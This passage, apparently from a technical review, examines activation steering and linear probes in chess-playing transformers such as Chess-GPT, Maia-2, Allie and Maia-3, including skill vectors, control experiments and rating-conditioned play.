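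Karvonen could not tell whether the rest is missing because the networks play poorly in unfamiliar positions or because the vector is too crude to bring out all their ability. The vector is crude partly because it shifts every game by the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds 4 to the probe's log-odds that the player is strong. Steering would move an ordinary game from −1 to 3, a 95% probability of a strong player, but would move a game with a random opening from −6 to −2, a probability of only 12%. In the second case, the steered network could still be predicting weak play. Running the probe again after steering would show whether this happens.

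If it does, an experimenter could choose a separate scale for each position, so that the log-odds always reach the same target $t$:

$$\alpha = \frac{t - p \cdot x}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

Karvonen tried a similar rule in another experiment, where he removed a piece from the network's internal representation of the board. He subtracted the probe's vector for that piece and checked whether the network's next moves would be legal if the piece were gone. In the larger model, the edit raised the share of such moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. Setting the scale by a target did 1 to 2 points worse than using one fixed scale. When he tried many scales on each position, at least one produced legal moves about 98% of the time, so the fixed scale was too weak or too strong in some positions. The 98% figure is optimistic, though, because it relies on picking the best scale afterwards.

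### How strong an edit can be

A skill edit has no effect if its scale is too small, and makes Chess-GPT produce illegal moves and then random characters if its scale is too large. Karvonen kept the edits small enough that more than 98% of moves stayed legal. But a model whose moves are legal exactly 98% of the time has only a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one, compared with 92% for a model at 99.8%. Near the 98% limit, part of a drop in win rate could come from damage to the network's ability to follow the rules rather than from weaker but normal play.

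Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured how the best strength changes during a game. They trained a 12-layer chess transformer and removed pieces from its board representation, much as Karvonen had done. Their scale $\eta$ gives the length of the added vector relative to the normalised activation. They tried values from 0 to 2 on 500 games and measured how much probability the network then gave to moves that would be legal without the piece. The best scale at move $x$ was approximately

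$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x} .$$

This gives 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and 0.30 from the fifth onward. With a well-chosen scale, the edit succeeded 92% of the time after the first move. The range of workable scales also narrowed as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each new token adds proportionally less to the residual stream, and that later activations contain finer detail that a strong edit can overwrite.

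Almost all of the decline happens in the first few moves. In Karvonen's random-board games, Chess-GPT starts playing only after the opening, by which point the formula is nearly flat, so his constant scale is not an obvious mistake. The narrowing range is a bigger concern, because a scale that suits move 12 might be too strong at move 40. But removing one piece is a much more specific change than raising skill, and nobody seems to have measured the best scale for a skill vector at each move.

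### Skill, or something correlated with it

When Karvonen removes a piece from the board representation, he can say in advance which moves should become illegal. When he adds a skill vector, he can predict only that the model will win more games, which many kinds of change could cause. Strong and weak games differ in more than the quality of the moves. By turn 25, strong players may have chosen different openings, given fewer pointless checks or kept more pieces on the board. Because the skill vector is contrastive, it contains all these average differences, and any of them might explain the better results.

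The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, but Karvonen does not report one for the skill edits. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) ran this control for piece removal in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. The network's first choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases with the random vector and in 0.05% with the probe vector. By analogy, a random vector would probably not have improved Chess-GPT's play on random boards.

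However, random vectors are a weak control. Davis and colleagues also added the network's own activation from six tokens later in the game, scaled to the same length, and the probability on legal moves fell from 0.997 to 0.55. The network is evidently much more sensitive to vectors that resemble its own activations, which random vectors are unlikely to do. A skill vector could therefore do better than random vectors without representing skill.

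A stronger control uses a placebo, a vector built the same way for a related concept. In 2026, *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* applied one to a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess without searching ahead. The target concept was the absolute pin, in which a piece cannot legally move because moving would expose its king to an enemy bishop, rook or queen. A linear probe detected pins much better than several baselines, and shifting activations along the pin direction changed the network's estimate of who was winning.

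The placebo was the direction for a broader concept, a king lined up with such an attacker. At the same strength, it changed the estimate more than the pin direction did, even though the two directions were almost perpendicular. A change in the output was therefore poor evidence that the network had responded to the pin itself. The network's recommended move also rarely changed. In both this network and one with 9 million parameters, the probe worked best in different layers from those where the edits had the most effect.

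Karvonen's result avoids one of these problems, because a win rate depends on the moves the model plays. The placebo problem remains. Placebo vectors for Chess-GPT could contrast long games with short ones, or crowded boards with nearly empty ones, among players with the same rating. If one of them raised the win rate on random boards as much as the skill vector does, the skill vector's gain would not be evidence that it represents skill.

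Even a careful causal experiment can lead researchers to mislabel a component. *Fork Around and Find Out*, a series of posts about another chess transformer, first described one attention head as a detector of knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Later tests designed to challenge that description showed that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

Even when a vector represents skill, editing activations along it can change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that changing activations along a chosen direction can activate a dormant pathway of this kind. To test whether random openings weaken Chess-GPT through its skill estimate, an experimenter could hold the activation's component along the skill vector at its usual value for standard games. If the model then played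 well after a random opening, its normal response to such openings would depend on that component.

The evidence also depends on how the steering strength is set. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely steer language models under ordinary linear steering but can do so when the steering strength adapts to the context. Karvonen used the same scale in every position, so his gains cannot come from adjusting the steering strength at each move. A scale that varied with the position might restore more of Chess-GPT's playing strength, but it would need to be compared with a random vector whose scale could vary just as flexibly.

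The clearest test of whether the vector represents skill would use human games instead of results against Stockfish. If the vector does represent skill, adding it should improve the network's predictions of strong players' moves and worsen its predictions of weak players' moves, and subtracting it should do the opposite. A vector that only damages the network would worsen both predictions. One that only makes the network more decisive would probably not improve its predictions of weak players' moves when subtracted.

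### Attempts to repeat the result

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the skill vector, although Karvonen released his code, models and data. Davis and colleagues cite his skill edit but change only the board representation in their own model. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* studies how such a network computes where the pieces are. Gillin's probes cover the board and common tactics but not player strength.

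The nearest later evidence comes from Maia-2, a chess transformer that receives the players' ratings as input. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions where it blunders when given low ratings but finds the best move when given high ones. Strengthening features linked to relevant chess concepts raised its accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. A network can therefore play below its ability when its input specifies a weak player. Chess-GPT has no such input, so the same claim about it still depends on showing that its own estimate of skill has this effect.

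## Chess models that receive a rating as input

Chess-GPT has to infer the players' strength from their moves. Three other chess transformers, Maia-2 (2024), Allie (2024) and Maia-3 (May 2026), receive the ratings as input, so an experimenter can change the rating without changing the position. All three learn to predict the moves people make in online games, including their mistakes.

A player's rating comes from earlier games, so a perfect predictor given a rating of 1500 would play roughly like all the 1500-rated players in its data, not just those who happened to win.

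### Where the rating enters

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) sort ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They chose categories because players' behaviour does not change in proportion to their rating. The network learns a separate vector of 128 numbers for each category.

A convolutional network, which receives no rating, first turns the board into eight tokens. Each token is a learned feature map that covers the whole board. Two transformer blocks then process the tokens, and this is where the rating comes in. In each attention head, the query $q_i$ of every token gains the same extra term $s$, which a linear layer computes from the two players' rating vectors. Leaving out the usual scaling, the attention score of token $i$ for token $j$ becomes

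$$(q_i + s)\cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + s \cdot k_j ,$$

where $k_j$ is the key of token $j$. The added part, $s \cdot k_j$, is the same whichever token is attending. A change of rating therefore makes a head attend more to some feature maps and less to others, by amounts that depend on the position. In the first block, the rating can do nothing else. It changes how much each head takes from each feature map but not what the head would write from it.

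Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced, reads a game as a sequence of moves, with one token per move. Two further tokens at the start carry the players' ratings. A separate token for every possible rating would leave few training games for each, and nothing in the input would indicate that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie instead learns one "weak" vector for a rating of 500 and one "strong" vector for 3000. For a rating of $k$, it mixes them:

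$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

At a rating of 1800, $\gamma$ is 1200/2500, or 0.48, so the token is 48% weak and 52% strong.

Maia-3 (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*) uses the same kind of mix, with the weak vector at a rating of 0 and the strong one at 5000, so a rating of 1800 is 64% weak and 36% strong. The model has one token for each of the 64 squares. Each token starts with 96 numbers for the pieces on that square now and in the seven previous positions, followed by a 128-number vector for each player's rating. The two ratings take up 256 of the 352 input numbers on every square.

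| Model | Form of the rating | Where it enters | What else the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | One of 11 learned vectors | Attention queries in both blocks | The current position |
| Allie | Mix of two learned vectors | Two tokens before the first move | Every earlier move |
| Maia-3 | Mix of two learned vectors | All 64 square tokens | The current position and the last seven |

### Comparison with a return token

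Allie's rating token follows a straight line, just like the return token in a decision transformer. Rearranging the formula gives

$$e_k = k\,\frac{e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}}}{2500} + \left(1.2\,e_{\text{weak}} - 0.2\,e_{\text{strong}}\right),$$

which is a number times a learned vector plus a constant vector, the form $Ru + b$ from the one-layer derivation. Monroe and colleagues point out that entering the rating as a plain number would give Maia-3 the same capacity. They kept the vectors because the design could later be extended to the styles of individual players.

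The designs differ more in how the rating reaches the move prediction. Allie gives the rating its own tokens, as a decision transformer does with return-to-go, so only attention heads can carry it to the position where the network predicts a move. In Maia-3, every square token contains the rating from the start, so an MLP layer can combine it with the piece on that square without attention.

Maia-3's input format resembles that of DT-Concat, the decision transformer that combined return and state in one token and performed badly when the requested return was outside the range of its training data. Maia-3 may have the same weakness at extreme ratings. Maia-2 avoids this problem because its top rating category covers everyone from 2000 upward, so a user cannot enter an extreme rating.

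Allie and Maia-3 can infer skill from the game so far as well as from the rating they receive. When Monroe and colleagues gave a 5-million-parameter Maia-3 the seven previous positions, its accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. They suggest that the history provides information about the player. It could also help by revealing a plan the player has begun to carry out.

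An experimenter could make the rating conflict with the skill suggested by the moves by giving Allie a random opening and a rating of 2500. If Allie then played badly, it might be because it had inferred low skill from the moves, as with Chess-GPT. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues ran Allie on games of random moves, but to check whether it follows the rules. Its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time, or 96.6% when the player was in check.

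### What a different rating changes

Tang and colleagues found that changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's predicted move in at most 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

In one puzzle with a mate in one, the probability of the mating move rose from 0.22 at an input rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move became the top prediction at 1500. A gradual change in probability can produce an abrupt change in the predicted move, much as it can in the gridworld sweeps.

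Maia-2's predictions vary more smoothly with rating than those of its predecessor, a set of nine separate networks, one for each rating level. Over a sample of 100,000 positions, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and in 1% for the older set. Maia-2 may still be accurate in some of the other 73%, because people at one level may learn a rule of thumb that misleads them in some positions, and a good predictor should then show a dip in the probability of the correct move at that level.

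These figures describe predictions. To measure playing strength, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had versions of Allie play people on Lichess. They set the rating input of the main versions to the opponent's rating, so a well-calibrated model would score 50% against everyone. The experiment covered 7,483 games, including some played by the older Maia. The best version of Allie differed from its opponents' level by an average of 49 rating points, over a range from 1000 to 2600. By the Elo formula, a player 49 points stronger than the opponent scores about 57%.

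That version also searched through possible continuations before each move, and searched longer where the network predicted that a person would think longer. The version without search, which sampled moves from the network's predictions, was clearly less well calibrated. The 49 points therefore reflect both the network and the search, and the rating input accounts for only part of that result.

### Lost knowledge or unused knowledge

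Jiao and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for why Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating. Under skill-dependent knowledge encoding, the low rating weakens the network's representation of what is happening on the board, such as a threat to the queen. Under skill-dependent knowledge externalisation, the network represents the threat just as well as it would at a high rating but still predicts that the player will overlook it.

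In theory, a network trained to predict weak players' moves should still represent threats that some of those players miss. Suppose 60% of weak players move an attacked queen to safety and 40% miss the attack. A network that no longer represented the attack could not assign 60% probability to the moves that save the queen, so it would predict weak players less accurately.

Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions. In each one, Maia-2's top move is a blunder at the lowest rating, but from some higher rating upward it is the engine's best move. They count a move as a blunder if it lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They trained linear probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, separately for each of the 11 ratings and after each of the two transformer blocks. Of these concepts, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers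 than defenders. The rest cover forks, pins, king and queen safety, and structural features such as a pair of bishops.

Average probe accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes also transferred between ratings, and those trained at the highest rating and tested at the lowest were still right about 93% of the time. Errors rose from about 4% to 7%, however, so the rating does change the representation somewhat.

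Maia-2's design makes this stability less surprising. Its convolutional network processes the board before the model uses any rating, and the residual stream carries the network's output forward. Any information about attackers and defenders in that output will survive unless later blocks erase it. Running the same probes on the tokens before the first block would show how much of the 96% was already present.

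A result in the 2024 paper on Maia-2 seems to conflict with this finding. Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict the chess engine Stockfish's evaluation of a position, and these probes became more accurate as the rating rose. Probes for whether a player had two bishops or could capture the queen did not become more accurate. The two papers agree on these simple concepts, which are both among the 172 concepts, but they do not settle whether a low rating weakens the network's representation of who is winning.

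The model may still have the knowledge even if its final vector tracks Stockfish's evaluation less closely at low ratings. That vector also feeds an output that predicts the game's result, and an advantage that only a master could convert has little effect on the result between beginners. A good predictor therefore has reason to track the evaluation less closely when ratings are low.

### Recovering the better move

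Probes show only that information is present, so Jiao and colleagues also tried to make the network act on it. In one experiment, they retrained only the policy head, the final linear layer that turns a vector of 1,024 numbers into move scores. They trained a separate head for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, using the best move as the target at every rating.

In another experiment, they left the weights alone and used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to each concept. They then strengthened those features in the second block while the model ran. The table gives the share of test positions in which the top move was the best move:

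| Supplied rating | Unchanged | Random features strengthened | Relevant features strengthened | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The retrained heads nearly closed the gap between low and high ratings. Heads trained only on vectors from the highest rating did almost as well, reaching 80.0% in the lowest band, so the result does not depend on training with low-rating examples. Strengthening features recovered less of the gap, but it changed the accuracy of the concept probes by under one percentage point. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the results mainly support unused knowledge as the explanation, though they do not claim it is the only mechanism.

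The unchanged model's 14.4% makes the gap look wider than it is. Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the top move at the lowest rating is wrong, so accuracy at that rating is zero by construction. But the best move could still be a close second. In the mate-in-one puzzle, it already had a probability of 0.22 at a rating of 1100. A modest increase in probability can make a close second the top choice. Reporting the best move's probability at each rating would show how often this happened.

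The choice of positions also made the retrained heads' task easier. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each head only on positions in which the best move deals with that head's concept. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move captures on e5, so the head can learn to favour captures there. That leaves little to determine except which piece should capture.

Except at the lowest ratings, the heads did worse than the original head on other concepts, which fits this explanation. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the recovery is specific to each concept, but a head that had only learned to favour captures on e5 would also fail on other concepts. One head trained on all the concepts together would be a fairer test, because its training would not reveal the theme of a test position. The feature experiment has a milder form of the same problem, since the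 experimenters chose which concept to strengthen in each position.

There is therefore strong evidence that Maia-2 still represents simple facts about the board at low ratings, but weaker evidence that it also computes the best move without playing it.

The original policy head is the same at every rating and does not take the rating as a separate input, so whatever makes the model predict a blunder must already be in the vector that reaches the head. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn that successfully retraining the head does not show that the mechanism is there. The mechanism has to start in the attention queries, where the rating enters.

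### Which heads respond to the rating

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) traces the rating through part of Maia-3. It uses the 23-million-parameter version, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads, and covers 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. Litman's earlier posts on knight forks in Maia-3, *Fork Around and Find Out*, used only a supplied rating of 2700, so they could not show whether the same heads matter at other ratings. No comparable experiment traces the rating through Maia-2's attention heads.

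Litman collected positions where one move attacks the enemy king and queen together. He removed each head in turn and recorded how much the logit of the forking move changed. Writing $m_\ell$ for the total size of these changes in layer $\ell$, he summarised them as a centre of mass:

$$\text{average depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It increased at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces.

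The shift comes mainly from deeper heads gaining influence. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential on knight forks as the rating rose, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The layer-5 head's attention pattern follows the knight's move. Litman suggests that the early head computes something basic to all forks, and that a higher rating brings in more specialised heads.

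Each step of 100 rating points changes Maia-3's mix of weak and strong vectors by exactly 2 percentage points, but the model's response is far from linear. For knight forks, the step from 700 to 800 increased the average depth by 0.169 layers, while the step from 2400 to 2500 increased it by only 0.013. More than half of the total shift occurred below 1100.

Some of the shift is unrelated to forks. As the rating rose, moves that lose a piece also came to depend on heads 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even though these moves became less probable. In the full set of knight forks, the forking move shifted by 0.85 layers and the best alternative in the same positions by 0.34, so about 0.51 layers of the shift are specific to the fork.

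The measure tracks the logit of one move, but the model's choice depends only on differences between logits, so a head that raised every move's logit equally would count as influential without changing the model's play. The measure also leaves out the MLP layers, which in Maia-3 can use the rating directly.

Litman's result is compatible with both of Jiao and colleagues' hypotheses. The deeper heads might use information about forks that is present at every rating, or they might compute something that the network does not represent at low ratings. Training fork probes in each layer of Maia-3, at low and high ratings, would help distinguish the two. The code page for the older model, CSSLab's *Maia-2*, recommends Maia-3 for new projects, so someone may run such a study.

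### Playing above the level of the data

A user might hope to get stronger play than any in the data by supplying a rating above any player's, and the mixing formula accepts such a rating. At 3500, Allie's $\gamma$ is −0.2, so the token is 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. In Maia-3, even the strong vector by itself is outside the data, because the best human ratings are around 3000, which is a mix of 40% weak and 60% strong. Monroe and colleagues describe the strong vector as engine-level, but the network can't learn from human games how an engine rated 5000 plays. As with out-of-range returns in decision transformers, play might improve, level off or collapse.

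A better-supported way to make a model play better than the players in its training data is to sample moves at a low temperature, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did in *Transcendence*. At temperature $T$, the program raises each move's probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

How much this helps depends on how varied the players' mistakes are. Suppose 40% of the players find the best move in some position. In one case, the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. In another, they all make the same mistake. The chance that the program plays the best move is then:

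| Temperature | Six different mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |

When players share a mistake, a low temperature makes the model play worse. This may explain why the model that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, if the mistakes that remain at that level are more alike.

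Zhang, Jacob and colleagues combined a high rating with a low temperature to estimate the maximum strength of Allie's network without search. They set the rating to 2500 and always played the network's most probable move, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero.

In the positions that Jiao and colleagues studied, however, Maia-2's top prediction at the lowest rating is a blunder, so lowering the temperature would make that blunder more likely.
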